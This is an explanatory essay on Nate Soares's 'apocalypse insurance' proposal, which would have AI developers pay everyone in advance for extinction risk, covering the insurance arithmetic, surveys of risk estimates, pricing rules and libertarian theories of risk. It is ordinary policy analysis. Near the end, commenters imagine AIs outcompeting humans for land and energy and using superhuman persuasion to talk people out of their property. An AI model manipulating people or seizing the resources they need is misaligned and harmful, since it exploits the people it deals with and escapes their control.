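# Nate Soares's "apocalypse insurance" and the libertarian case for making AI developers pay for risk

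## Soares's argument that imposing uncovered risk is a form of theft

Apocalypse insurance is Nate Soares's name for payments that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would owe, in advance, to everyone whose life they put at risk. Soares is a longtime leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. He believes that companies building such AI with today's understanding may well kill everyone, and argued this at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His insurance proposal is much narrower and appeared earlier, on 28 November 2023, in the post *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

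Soares sympathises with libertarianism but wants AI development to stop, and in the post he answers the charge that this is inconsistent. Libertarians want a small state and hold that people should be free to do as they like with their own bodies and property, provided they leave others the same freedom. To a critic, Soares seems to favour free markets except when he dislikes the outcome. He replies with the old saying that your right to swing your fist ends where my nose begins. Objecting to a punch is consistent with libertarianism, and whether objecting to AI development is too depends on how closely building a dangerous machine resembles throwing a punch.

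### From lead dust to an unpayable bill

Soares's next example is harder than a punch because the harm isn't deliberate. A neighbour sets up a factory, and its lead dust threatens the health of the child next door. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders without compensating them. The child's parents could hire guards to shut the factory, but the neighbour could hire guards too. Soares prefers the common free-market answer, which is to let the factory run if its owner pays for the damage. If the damage is very large, the bill gives the owner a strong reason to switch to another metal or keep the dust in.

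Courts already impose such bills through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under negligence, the factory owner pays only if he was not careful enough, for instance if he left out a filter that any sensible owner would have fitted. Under strict liability, he pays however careful he was. A court can sometimes add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's loss meant to punish or deter. Soares does not choose among these rules, but his talk of billing people for what they impose on others fits strict liability better, since lead dust from a well-run factory does the child no less harm.

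Soares grants that billing people for the harms they cause has drawbacks. Somebody must work out the damages and make people pay them, and many small harms do not justify the bureaucracy or the chilling effect on ordinary life.

A worse problem arises when someone causes more damage than they can pay for. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. If a court orders a person with one million dollars to pay ten million, the victims go without the other nine. The threat of a judgment also deters that person too little, because they can lose at most one million. Limited liability makes the problem more common. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims can collect only from the company's assets. Soares describes limited liability as a "risk subsidy" because the owners collect all the profit from a dangerous venture and bear only part of the loss.

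### Insurance as the remedy

Soares's remedy is insurance, which he illustrates with a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing ten times as much damage as they can pay for. If each owns $100,000, for example, each has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Without insurance, whoever has the accident pays $100,000 and the victims bear the remaining $900,000. Each person therefore imposes $10,000 of expected harm on others but can expect to pay only $1,000 of it, and their neighbours subsidise the other $9,000.

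Now suppose the hundred agree in advance to pool their money. The expected number of accidents among them is 100 × 0.01, or one, so the expected loss is $1 million. If they share it equally, each pays in $10,000, a tenth of their wealth. If one accident happens, the pool fully compensates the victims and nobody goes bankrupt. The group can therefore carry on with an activity none of its members could responsibly have taken up alone.

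That is an average, and the actual number of accidents varies. The chance of no accidents is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and the chance of exactly one is also about 37%. The remaining 26% of the time, there are two or more accidents and a fund of $1 million runs short. The members can then pay in again, since together they own $10 million, enough to cover ten accidents, and the chance of more than ten is below one in a hundred million. A bigger pool needs less extra money per member. Ten thousand such people should expect 100 accidents, give or take about ten, and contributing 13% of their wealth instead of 10% would cover nearly every outcome.

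All of this depends on the accidents being independent. Suppose the hundred people all rely on the same faulty valve, so that there is a 1% chance of a hundred accidents at once and a 99% chance of none. The expected loss is still $1 million, but if the valve fails, the damage is $100 million and the pool holds at most $10 million. The victims recover ten cents on the dollar, the same as they would have without a pool. The pool would also fail to cover a single $50 million accident, because that is more than all the members own. The scheme requires people to be alive afterwards to pay and to be paid. Human extinction meets none of these conditions, which is why Soares says that apocalypse insurance, unlike ordinary insurance, must pay out before the event.

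Pooling alone also does nothing to prevent accidents. If everyone contributes the same tenth, a careless member saves nothing by becoming careful. An insurer who wants fewer accidents has to charge more for dangerous conduct. Soares proposes this for AI companies, with premiums that depend on how they behave and make reckless behaviour unaffordable.

Soares argues that people who take large risks with the lives or property of others, without the money or insurance to cover them, keep the gains if things go well and leave others with the losses if they do not. He calls this "just theft with extra steps". He thinks a free market depends on stopping it as much as on stopping ordinary theft, and that a society should use whatever means it uses against thieves. He accuses AI companies of taking such risks with everybody's life, liberty and property, a charge that would no longer apply if they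 paid for the risk. In a footnote, Soares applies the same reasoning to the punch. His neighbours are welcome to hit him if they pay a price he would cheerfully accept, but if they will not pay it, the punch is theft.

The step from "subsidy" to "theft" is the weakest part of the argument. The arithmetic of the hundred people shows that an uninsured risk-taker shifts costs onto others, but it cannot settle whether that violates their rights. A thief takes a specific thing from a specific owner, whereas most people who live under a small risk never lose anything to it. Soares partly allows for this difference. He notes that theft is much easier to detect than risk is to assess, and in the comments below the post he used a more guarded phrase, "an indirect form of probabilistic theft".

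### What Soares does not claim

Soares says he is not trying to work out a full scheme. He does not expect the world to adopt one and doubts that it could handle the logistics. When a commenter complained that the proposal was underspecified, Soares agreed and said he had meant to make a theoretical point about uncovered risk and when the payment must arrive.

Soares leaves several questions open, including how to estimate the risk. He mentions large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events and the prices serve as estimates of probability, but does not develop the idea. Extinction would deprive all later generations of their lives, and he does not know whether they count as parties to the bargain or how anyone could bill the developers on their behalf. He is also unsure what the companies might pay with. In practice, he instead advises a worldwide halt to AI development,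 enforced by states, which he regards as a last resort.

It would therefore be unfair to fault the post for not setting prices or explaining how to collect payment. Soares argues that if developers expose everyone to a large risk that they cannot cover, a believer in free markets can tell them to pay or stop without giving up any principle. The argument still depends on developers actually imposing such a risk, and Soares relies on a survey for its size.

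### The survey behind the 93% figure

Soares writes that 93% of the people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance of AI destroying a large fraction of the future's value. The figure comes from Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). Between 3 and 26 May, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk. The recipients belonged to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people, roughly 38%, replied.

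Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

Soares's figure matches the individual answers, which Bensinger published. Forty-one of the 44 respondents (93%) gave at least 10% to one question or the other, counting one person who gave ranges starting at 10%. On the first question alone, 38 did (86%), and on the second, 40 did (91%). Many people chose exactly 10%, so these shares would be much lower if the threshold were "more than 10%". Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to the first question. Of the 19 respondents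 who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

The phrase "the people working on the problem" is too broad for the survey's 44 volunteers. Many people who study AI risk took up the subject because it worried them, and Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. The wording of the survey question matters even more for Soares's purpose, because apocalypse insurance is supposed to compensate living people for the risk of being killed, and the survey did not measure that risk. One respondent pointed out that a wonderful future could count as a drastic loss if it might have been far better still, and said that a question about outright destruction would have drawn a lower number.

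A much larger survey came closer. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a figure at Soares's own threshold, reporting that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform humans at every task. The response rate was only 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, though the group took steps to keep worried researchers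 from being over-represented. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between 93% and 38% is wide, and the people Soares cites are not typical of AI researchers.

People with a special interest in the danger still give high estimates. The organisers of a February 2026 meeting of leaders in the field polled attendees, and the median of the 59 answers was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

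For AI researchers in general, the 2023 answers are still used as a reference point. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and compared their answers, which had a median of 10%, with those of the 2023 researchers. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that progress and opinion in AI move so fast that survey results a few years old may no longer be valid. There are signs of growing concern, at least about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But researchers could want a slowdown while holding very different estimates of the risk, so this result does not update the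 5% figure.

The lower number, 5%, would be enough for Soares's argument. In his own example, a 1% chance of causing unpayable damage was enough to call for insurance, and no company could pay for the loss at issue here. He could also quote the developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the company gave AI a more than 10% chance of killing all humans, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neither number is a measurement, but the accusation that developers are taking risks with other people's lives is harder to dismiss when the estimates come from the developers themselves.

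## Why no insurer can pay after an extinction, and whether paying in advance works

If a law required AI companies to insure themselves against killing everyone, insurers should be glad to sell the policy for almost nothing, however large the promised payout. A claim could arise only if everyone were dead, including the claimants, the courts and the insurer, so the insurer would never have to pay. The company could then obey the law without changing anything it does. Soares reports that people regularly raised this objection when he described his idea to them.

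Lawsuits fail for the same reason. The finance columnist Matt Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, wrote that nobody would pay if AI wiped out humanity, because no humans would remain to sue. A commenter on *Foom Liability*, which discusses a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, argued that courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, meaning the right to bring it, and that an extinction leaves no such person.

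Setting more money aside does not help, because an extinction would leave nobody to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. These bonds solve a different problem, which is that an insurer may not have enough money to pay its customers.

### Paying everyone first

Soares accepts all this and proposes payment in advance. He argues that if someone wants to do something that might kill you, there is presumably a sum they could pay you now for permission. He expects readers to object that no sum would be enough, and replies that people already tolerate aeroplanes flying over their houses, though each has a small chance of crashing and killing someone below. A strict libertarian could bill the airlines for that risk. If the risk were one in a hundred million a year,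 and the person below valued their life at $10 million, the bill would be ten cents a year. Both sides can gain from such a trade when the risk is small and the business is profitable. Soares thinks AI developers owe the public a much larger payment of the same kind.

One commenter correctly objected that a payment made in advance isn't insurance. Insurance pays people after they suffer a loss. Under Soares's scheme, everyone is paid beforehand and keeps the money if nothing goes wrong. The payment resembles the extra wages a miner earns for dangerous work, or a pollution tax whose proceeds go to the neighbours.

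A private insurer can lose its own money if it charges too little for a dangerous customer. When developers pay in advance, the payment is the same whatever happens, so nobody loses money by setting it too low. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a comment collected in *All of Scott Alexander's Comments + Replies*, objected that guaranteed payments set by a central planner are a poor way to discover the right price. The scheme would still discourage recklessness if somebody could work out how much each company's conduct adds to the danger.

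### Two ways to set the price

Soares's post uses two different rules for setting the price, without separating them. The first is a person's asking price, the smallest payment for which they would freely take the risk. He uses this rule when he writes of paying people enough to offset the risk, or of a neighbour who may punch him for a price he would cheerfully accept. Near the end, he writes that premiums would be proportional to the risk of destroying the world times the size of the "cosmic endowment", meaning everything that humanity and its descendants could make of the universe. Under this second rule, an assessor calculates the developer's bill, and nobody has to agree to it.

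The standard legal terms for this difference come from Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which describes three ways the law protects what people are entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. A house normally has this protection, so its owner may turn down ten times the market price. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage a thing without permission if they pay a value that a court or other official body sets. A driver who wrecks your car owes you what the court thinks it was worth, even if you would never have sold it for that. Inalienability covers things that the owner may not sell at any price, such as their own freedom.

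Calabresi and Melamed also explained why the law punishes thieves instead of only charging them for what they take. If a thief owed only the market value, anyone could force a sale at that price, and every property rule would become a liability rule. By calling uncovered risk theft, Soares puts people's lives under a property rule, which fits the asking price, but his formula for premiums belongs to a liability rule. Under a property rule, he has to answer for people who refuse to sell, and under a liability rule, for disagreement about how large the charge should be.

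### What the assessed charge would come to

Alexander applied the second rule in his comment. He took a forecast that AI had a 0.38% chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 times its yearly output, or about $2,000 trillion. The expected loss is 0.0038 × $2,000 trillion, or $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, that is about $99 billion a year for the whole industry, or about $12 per person per year for a population of 8.2 billion.

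The 0.38% figure dates from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It was the median answer of the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, while the specialists' median was 3%. Later estimates also vary widely. In the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of worried specialists put it at 20%. The median was 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and 25% in the February 2026 poll of leaders in the field. These questions did not all cover the same event or period, but the bill would still depend heavily on whose estimate the assessor believed.

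| Chance of disaster | Industry's yearly bill | Yearly payment per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $31 billion | $4 |
| 0.38% | $99 billion | $12 |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion | $158 |
| 10% | $2.6 trillion | $317 |
| 25% | $6.5 trillion | $792 |

Even at 0.38%, the industry's bill would be twice the revenue of a hypothetical AI company that takes in $50 billion a year. At 10%, the threshold Soares uses, it would be about fifty times that revenue. The assessed charge would therefore stop AI development at the probabilities worried researchers give. At the sceptics' 0.12%, the largest companies might be able to pay.

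Alexander said that valuing the world by its output leaves out the value of human life and so gives a vast underestimate. His $2,000 trillion comes to about $244,000 per living person. American policymakers use around $10 million per life, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). If everyone on Earth counted at that rate, the bill at 0.38% would rise from $99 billion to about $4 trillion a year. Poorer countries generally use lower values, since people with less money can pay less for safety. Scaling the American figure to average world income, about a sixth of the American level, still gives roughly $650 billion a year. None of these sums includes the later generations in Soares's cosmic endowment. Including them would make the bill larger than a company could ever earn.

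Another problem is that equal instalments are fair only if the danger is spread evenly over the 77 years. If the whole 10% risk fell within the next decade, someone who died in the fifth year would have received only five of the 77 payments the developers owed them. To pay the full amount in advance, the industry would need $20 trillion a year for ten years.

Alexander worried that the formula charges too much for tiny risks. At his valuation, anyone with a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. This seemed to him almost like cheating, because a large enough loss makes even a negligible probability expensive. But he allowed that the charge might be fair and his intuition wrong.

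### When no price is high enough

The asking price avoids these arguments about what the world is worth, because each person decides what they would accept. The method works well for small risks. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates from the $10 million figure that an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of its output. In most versions of his model, he finds that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

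Jones asks what people would pay to be safe, while Soares asks what they would accept to be put in danger. The two amounts are close when the risk is small and far apart when it is large. In an example from *Life and Death Choices*, a man with $1,000 gives all of it to a robber to save his life, and could not have given more. But he may well refuse a benefactor who offers his estate $10 billion if he agrees to die. Someone with a right not to be put at risk is in the same position as the man considering the benefactor's offer, so Soares's principle calls for the larger amount. After an extinction, there would also be no estate to receive the money, which removes the one reason a parent might have had to accept.

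Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, studied how the asking price changes with the size of the risk in *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980). The price is nearly proportional to the risk when the risk is small. It then rises faster and faster, and beyond some level of risk no amount of money is enough. This happens because people can enjoy money only while alive, and each extra dollar adds less to their lives than the one before.

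A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Take a person who spends $40,000 a year and has 40 years to live. Let *c* be their spending as a multiple of the present level, score each year of life at 7 − 1/*c*, and score death at zero. A year at present is then worth 6. With these numbers they value their remaining life at about $9.6 million, close to the American figure. They will accept an immediate risk of death *p* in return for higher spending for life if

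(1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) ≥ 6.

A year can never score more than 7, however rich the person becomes. The largest acceptable risk is therefore one in seven, or about 14.3%. Economists also use a more generous assumption, logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. The score for a year is then 6 + ln *c*, which has no upper limit, so enough money could compensate the person for any risk short of certain death.

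| Risk of death | Yearly spending needed, if a year's score cannot exceed 7 | Yearly spending needed, with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $42,600 | $42,500 |
| 5% | $58,500 | $54,900 |
| 10% | $120,000 | $77,900 |
| 14% | $1.7 million | $106,000 |
| 25% | no sum is enough | $296,000 |
| 50% | no sum is enough | $16 million |

Jones had already applied this reasoning to AI in an earlier paper. As *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises it, very fast growth from AI is worth an existential risk only if people have nearly logarithmic utility or expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal. Longer life can justify the risk because extra years do not lose value as extra money does. If AI doubled the 40 years that the person in the example has left, they could accept a risk of up to 50% without any payment.

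An airline can also compensate the people under its flight path because they are few and the money comes from a much larger economy. AI developers would have to pay everybody at once, and the world cannot triple everyone's spending by printing money, because there would have to be three times as many goods and services to buy. At a risk of 10%, today's economy, even if developers owned all of it, could not supply the payment in the first column of prices.

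Soares does not see any of this as a reason to drop the principle. If no payment is enough, the developers do not have people's permission, and by his reasoning they should stop. But then the scheme no longer sets a price on the risk and amounts to a ban.

### One refusal is enough

Even at a modest risk, the developers would need the agreement of more than eight billion people. A commenter below the post said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million at his present wealth, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. He pointed out that one rich person could therefore block the developers, since they must compensate everyone. Someone who objects on principle could also block them, and nobody can say what payment a baby would accept.

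Other people would refuse in order to be paid more. A person who would settle for $1,000 can demand a billion once the project depends on their signature. Calabresi and Melamed gave this as a main reason for having liability rules. Their example was a town that wants to make a park out of land with a thousand owners, each of whom has an incentive to hold out for a large share of the gains. The usual solution is to let the town take the land at an assessed price. This prevents holdouts, but it also overrides any owner who sincerely did not want to sell. That owner can at least move somewhere else, which someone who refused a risk of extinction could not do.

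### Measuring a risk that nobody can bet on

An assessor needs a probability, and one commenter argued that no objective one exists. Probability can be understood as a person's degree of belief, which differs from person to person, or as a frequency in past data, and there are no past cases of AI causing an extinction. Another commenter observed that engineers face a milder form of this problem with nuclear reactors. If a reactor has three safety systems that each fail 1% of the time, multiplying gives a one in a million chance that all three fail together. But real meltdowns have tended to come from a single cause that defeated several systems at once, in which case the true figure may be closer to 1%.

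Soares suggests using large prediction markets to estimate the risk, but they have the same flaw as the insurance policy. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2100 if humanity has survived. Leaving interest aside, someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction should still be willing to buy it for 95 cents, because they lose the money only if they are dead. Buyers who think this way push the price towards $1, which makes extinction look very unlikely. A market could instead forecast smaller events that people will live to see, such as the result of a lawsuit against an AI company, but somebody would then have to judge what those events imply about extinction. Trout (2024) proposes surveying experts to estimate the risk and using the results to set a fee for each large training run.

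Prepaid bets are a partial answer. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky, the pessimist, was paid in advance, as Soares wants the public to be. Econlib (2012) called such contracts "uninsurance" and suggested that people confident of disaster could sell them up to the value of everything they owned. The main difficulty is convincing buyers that the seller will repay them.

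These bets are less informative about probability than they seem. Caplan's money doubles in 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank for less than that, he should prefer the loan however likely he thinks the end of the world is, because the bank collects nothing after an extinction either. Caplan would profit in any future he lives to see if his other investments earned less than 5.5%. The terms of the bet therefore depend heavily on interest rates and on how much each man wants to make his opinion public.

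### Paying with the future

Soares would let companies make some of their payments in fractions of the wealth their AI creates. Alexander thought this loophole could make the plan almost worthless. Suppose OpenAI intended to keep 10% of the universe and leave the rest to everyone else. It could settle its bill by keeping 9% instead. One per cent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so on paper the public would be generously compensated, but OpenAI would only have changed a number in an imaginary account and would be endangering people exactly as before.

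But a rule that accepted only cash could forbid a good bargain. Alexander imagined a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia. Many people would gladly take part, yet its developers might not have the money to pay for the risk in advance, so their failure to pay would not show that the project was a bad bargain.

Soares anticipated part of this problem in his post. He wrote that the cosmic endowment is not quite the developers' to give, and that perhaps they should borrow only against their own share of it. He also asked whether a company should be able to pledge all the value its AI might create, or only the part that would not exist without that company. Limiting pledges to that part would solve much of the problem. If a more careful group could deliver the same benefits five years later, the reckless company could pledge only the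 value of having them five years sooner.

Selling the shares would be a more practical test. A company that really expects enormous wealth can sell part of it to investors today and give the cash to the public. But even a very large share sale might not raise enough. The oil company Saudi Aramco raised about $29 billion in 2019 in one of the largest public offerings ever, which would not have covered one year of the industry's bill at 0.38%.

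### What Soares defends

Alexander concluded that economic mechanisms could probably solve all these problems, but that the proposal was underspecified. Soares agreed and returned to two principles. He argued that uncovered risk is an indirect kind of theft, and that when the victims would all be dead, the money has to go to them beforehand rather than to an insurer's actuaries. He concluded that even a strong believer in laissez-faire should think society is making a serious mistake by letting AI development continue at the present level of understanding.

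The case for paying people in advance survives the objections in this debate. Nobody in the comments found a way to compensate people after an extinction, and the complaint that advance payment isn't insurance is only about the word. The charge of theft is harder to defend when some people refuse permission. If imposing a risk without permission is theft, one refusal is enough to ground every aeroplane, and Soares plainly does not want that. He needs a rule for when a developer may go ahead over an individual's objection, and whoever applies the rule will have to decide how large the risk is and what a life is worth.

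## Libertarian positions on charging for risk, suing after harm and state bans

Libertarians have long argued about when one person may put another at risk without permission, mostly in cases involving pollution, aeroplanes and weapons. Soares thinks that imposing a serious risk is already a wrong, so the people exposed to it may charge for it before anyone gets hurt. Russian roulette makes this plausible. Suppose a stranger points a revolver with one loaded chamber at you while you sleep, pulls the trigger, and leaves when it doesn't fire. You have no injury to sue over and may never learn what happened, but most people would say that the stranger wronged you and that a witness could rightly have stepped in.

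Lester takes a similar view of much smaller dangers in *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*. He counts low-level radiation as an imposition, though a trivial one, if the people exposed have not consented. This would help Soares with the case of aeroplanes, because an airline could wrong the people under its flight path very slightly without giving any of them the right to ground it. Soares already accepts that many small harms are not worth billing for. But Lester's view weakens the comparison with theft, because the owner of a stolen pin may take it back however little it is worth.

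### Rothbard and Block

The economist Murray Rothbard built his political theory on the non-aggression principle, the rule that force is justified only against those who start or directly threaten it. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he wrote that such a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct". Under this test, force is justified against a robber who shows you a gun and demands your wallet, but not against someone whose conduct only makes a future injury more likely.

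Rothbard was thinking of the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Its supporters argued that drinking made people more likely to commit crimes, so the ban protected everyone else. Rothbard considered the ban itself an act of aggression. He argued that almost everything people do carries some risk, so no freedom would be secure if risk alone justified force. He therefore put the burden of proof on whoever uses force in self-defence. A commenter below Soares's post concluded that the risk of extinction from AI is too vague and too far in the future to count as aggression by this standard. Training an AI model is an overt act, but its makers are not threatening anyone with it.

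Rothbard's follower Walter Block has examined more specific cases. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) would forbid owning a hydrogen bomb on Earth, because its owner could not keep the damage away from innocent people. They would allow nuclear power stations because these aren't weapons, even though the damage from an explosion could not be kept away from innocent people either. In a passage quoted in *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2026), they argue that a ban on everything whose worst-case damage can't be contained would also cover aircraft and laboratories that study deadly viruses.

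By this reasoning, a company training an AI to write software resembles the virus laboratory and may continue. But whether something is a weapon depends on its purpose, which is a poor guide to how likely it is to kill people. A reactor with an even chance of exploding in its first year would still not be a weapon. Fegley and Dominiak, in their 2026 reply, object instead to the ban on the bomb. They think the Blocks judge whether an aggression has occurred by whether other people feel threatened, when they should judge it by property rights. If they are right, widespread fear of AI would prove nothing by itself, and Soares would have to show that the danger is real.

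### The trouble with degrees of risk

The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski made the best-known complaint about this approach in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013). Borrowing the revolver example from the economist David Friedman, he asked whether it matters if the gun holds one bullet or five. He saw only two answers consistent with the non-aggression principle. Either a risk is not aggression until it causes harm, which permits Russian roulette, or every risk is aggression, which forbids driving. Most people consider how likely and how bad the harm is, how much the activity matters and what a safer alternative would cost, but Zwolinski argued that the principle doesn't allow for any of these considerations.

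One defender of the principle replied that pointing a gun at someone is a direct threat, whereas exposing them to a possible accident is not, and that anyone who worries about falling aeroplanes can move somewhere safer. This answers the revolver example but not the case of a reckless laboratory, whose staff threaten nobody. Nor could anyone move out of range of a danger to the whole planet. A writer on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians argued that an atomic bomb would deter a tyrannical government at least as well as a handgun, and that the reason to forbid private bombs is that they put other people at intolerable risk. The writer therefore wanted to settle gun control by weighing costs and benefits rather than by philosophical arguments about rights.

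The strict view works better for ordinary accidents, because the victims can sue afterwards. Under that view, the danger of extinction is too remote to justify force beforehand, and nobody would be left to sue afterwards. A strict follower of Rothbard would therefore have no remedy, even if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was 50%.

Robert Nozick considered a rule very close to Soares's in the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance is itself a violation. He suggested that the limit might be lower for worse harms, but he saw no obvious way to justify any limit within a theory on which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights.

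Nozick also asked why people should not be free to do anything to others as long as they pay full compensation. One of his objections was that people would live in fear. If strangers could break your arm whenever they liked and then pay you fairly, you would dread it, and so would many people whose arms were never broken. Another was that exact compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so the person who did the harm keeps the entire gain, which the two would have bargained over in a voluntary deal. Both objections count against letting an official set the amount AI developers must pay. The charge would have to cover people's fear as well as the danger to them, and the developers would still keep all the profit above it.

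Nozick then considered forbidding people to run risks that they could not afford to pay for, which is roughly what Soares proposes. He was uneasy about this because so many everyday actions add to somebody's risk that a society which banned all those whose risks people could not cover would hardly be free. A person with epilepsy, for example, might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. As a compromise, Nozick proposed that others may forbid such a person to drive but must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying towards taxis. They owe no compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others, since that is not a normal part of anybody's life.

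Building AI more capable than people is more like the roulette than the driving. Hardly anyone does it, and companies banned from doing it could still sell weaker systems. If the ban also covered weaker systems, the companies and their customers would have a stronger claim to compensation.

### Who decides what counts as a danger

A commenter on Soares's post raised a more practical objection. Many people want a small state because governments tend to expand their powers in harmful ways, so they would let courts punish only a short list of clearly defined harms. Soares would instead charge people for harm that somebody expects them to cause. Without an agreed way to calculate the charge, a lawmaker could use it against any activity that a free society ought to tolerate. The commenter thought a workable version probably existed but seemed far off.

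Another commenter wrote that anyone who wants to restrict a libertarian's freedom can just say "internalize your externalities" and make up an externality. The examples ranged from eating hamburgers, because of climate change, to gay sex, because God might punish the whole city. One person replied that a real cost should be priced, for example with a carbon tax that makes hamburgers slightly more expensive, but that divine punishment is not real. A second person thought most of the secular examples were legitimate, but distinguished people who try to escape a cost, such as someone who admits that their litter harms wildlife and refuses to pay for cleaning it up, from people who disagree about cause and effect, such as someone who denies that gay sex causes hurricanes. This person argued that disagreements about cause and effect need courts whose rulings people respect even when they lose.

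This answer works well for litter, where the facts are easy to establish, but with AI the facts are in dispute. Most developers who reject Soares's bill would say that the risk is far smaller than he thinks, not that they are entitled to risk killing everyone. A court would have to choose between expert estimates that differ more than a hundredfold, with no past extinctions to check them against. Respected courts could settle who pays, but only by using much the same discretion that the first commenter feared.

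In a long comment, one of Soares's defenders tried to justify his conclusion by appealing to self-defence. In the commenter's first example, your neighbour Bob is planning to poison you. You may stop him before you swallow anything if a reasonable person who saw the evidence would be nearly certain of the plan. In the second, you may intervene because Bob stacks dynamite against your house, though he insists it is only for decoration. In the last, Bob builds a home-made nuclear reactor out of scientific curiosity. He wishes you no harm, but is far more confident than you are that he can avoid accidents. The commenter thought self-defence might cover this too, if a reasonable person would expect serious harm with high enough probability.

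The poison and dynamite cases could meet Rothbard's test, but the reactor case could not, because Bob threatens nobody. The commenter recognized that the "reasonable person" standard was dangerously flexible, and suggested that a trusted group of inspectors could approve some projects and condemn others. Such a group would closely resemble a regulator. The commenter also said that too few people agree about the dangers of AI for this to work yet, and that persuasion was the only realistic course, because individuals who attacked a laboratory would discredit their cause and delay the work only slightly.

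All these arguments assume that the disaster is an injury. One commenter imagined a slower disaster in which AIs become better than people at everything, take every job and outbid humans for land and energy until nothing is left for us. Nobody breaks a contract or steals anything. A libertarian would have to regard the humans as the losers of a fair competition and their demand for payment as extortion. The commenter took this as a reason to find a better theory than libertarianism.

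Another commenter replied that the outcome would be tolerable if every living person received a share of the universe now and courts enforced those titles. People could then rent their property to AIs and live on the income. The first commenter expected AIs to talk people out of their property, as loan sharks do with those who are bad with money. Others thought a free society could treat superhuman persuasion as a kind of theft, but nobody had a practical way to police it. Apocalypse insurance covers an AI that seizes the resources people need to live, but not one that buys them honestly.

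### Why Soares turns to states

In the 2023 post, Soares would have preferred to enforce payment by boycott. People would agree to basic terms of trade, including promises not to steal and to cover their liabilities, and would refuse to deal with anyone who broke them. One reader asked who would jail a researcher who went ahead without paying, and how that enforcer would differ from a state. Under Soares's arrangement, suppliers would refuse to sell the researcher chips or electricity, so nobody would need to go to jail. But each supplier could profit by breaking the boycott, and a developer might need only a few suppliers.

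Soares does not think the world can organise anything like this. States already exist, and they have managed to cooperate over nuclear weapons. He says he spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect government intervention to succeed, and turned to governments only after the research had not worked. He is still far from confident that an alliance of states would work.

A libertarian commenter argued that democratic governments would do no better than markets. Learning enough to vote for a good AI policy takes effort, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so voters have as little reason to contribute as anyone else. This is a fair reason to expect bad policy, but a government that does reach a decision can compel the last few holdouts, which a voluntary boycott cannot do.

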